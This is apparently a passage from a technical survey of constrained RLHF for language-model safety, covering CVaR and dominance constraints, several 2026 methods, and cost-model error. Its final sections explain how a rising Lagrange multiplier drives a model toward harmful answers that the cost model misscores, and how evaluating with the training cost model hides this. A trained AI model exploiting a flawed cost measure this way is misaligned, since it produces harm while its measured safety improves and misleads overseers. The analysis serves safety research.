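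A CVaR constraint limits the tail of the cost distribution directly. In the example with nine costs of −5 and one of 15, CVaR at level 0.9 is 15, so a limit of 0 rules the model out. Meeting that limit ensures that at most 10 per cent of responses are harmful. Some of the earlier difficulties with CVaR do not arise for language models. A response is a single action, so the policy needs no record of past costs, and a sample of 128,000 responses has 6,400 in its worst 5 per cent. If the threshold ν is fixed, the one-shot calculation applies unchanged with the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression in place of c, but the designer must still search over ν outside the dual problem.

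RAD, a 2026 method described in the same paper, constrains the whole cost distribution through a dominance condition. The simplest form of dominance requires that the trained model exceed each cost level no more often than a comparison model does. The trained model's CVaR is then no higher than the comparison model's at any confidence level.

### Work from 2026

Most of the newest methods change the algorithm but keep the average constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates in constrained RLHF so that the convergence guarantee applies to the final model. Some objectives have fixed weights and others are constraints with their own multipliers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between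 reward and cost as the model generates its answer.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on a harm constraint by fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a model with about a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's parameters. The algorithm samples several responses per prompt, scores them with the Safe RLHF project's unified cost model, and adjusts the multiplier using their average cost.

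### When the cost model is wrong

The unified cost model in Dai and colleagues' paper correctly classified 85.8 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe, and identified the more harmful of two responses 70.4 per cent of the time. A multiplier cannot correct these errors, because it responds only to the measured cost.

The multiplier can amplify the cost model's errors. Suppose two harmful answers to a prompt have the same reward, but the cost model scores one at 5 and mistakenly scores the other at −5. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the formula for π_λ multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At λ = 2, the factor is about 485 million. A stricter budget raises λ, which pushes the model harder towards harmful answers that the cost model misses, even as the measured cost falls.

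Testing the trained model with the same cost model used in training cannot reveal the cost model's errors. Zhang and colleagues' main safety results rely on such a test, though they added an evaluation by GPT. In Safe RLHF, the 2.45 per cent figure comes from human labels, and new attack prompts and labels added between rounds could help correct the cost model's errors.
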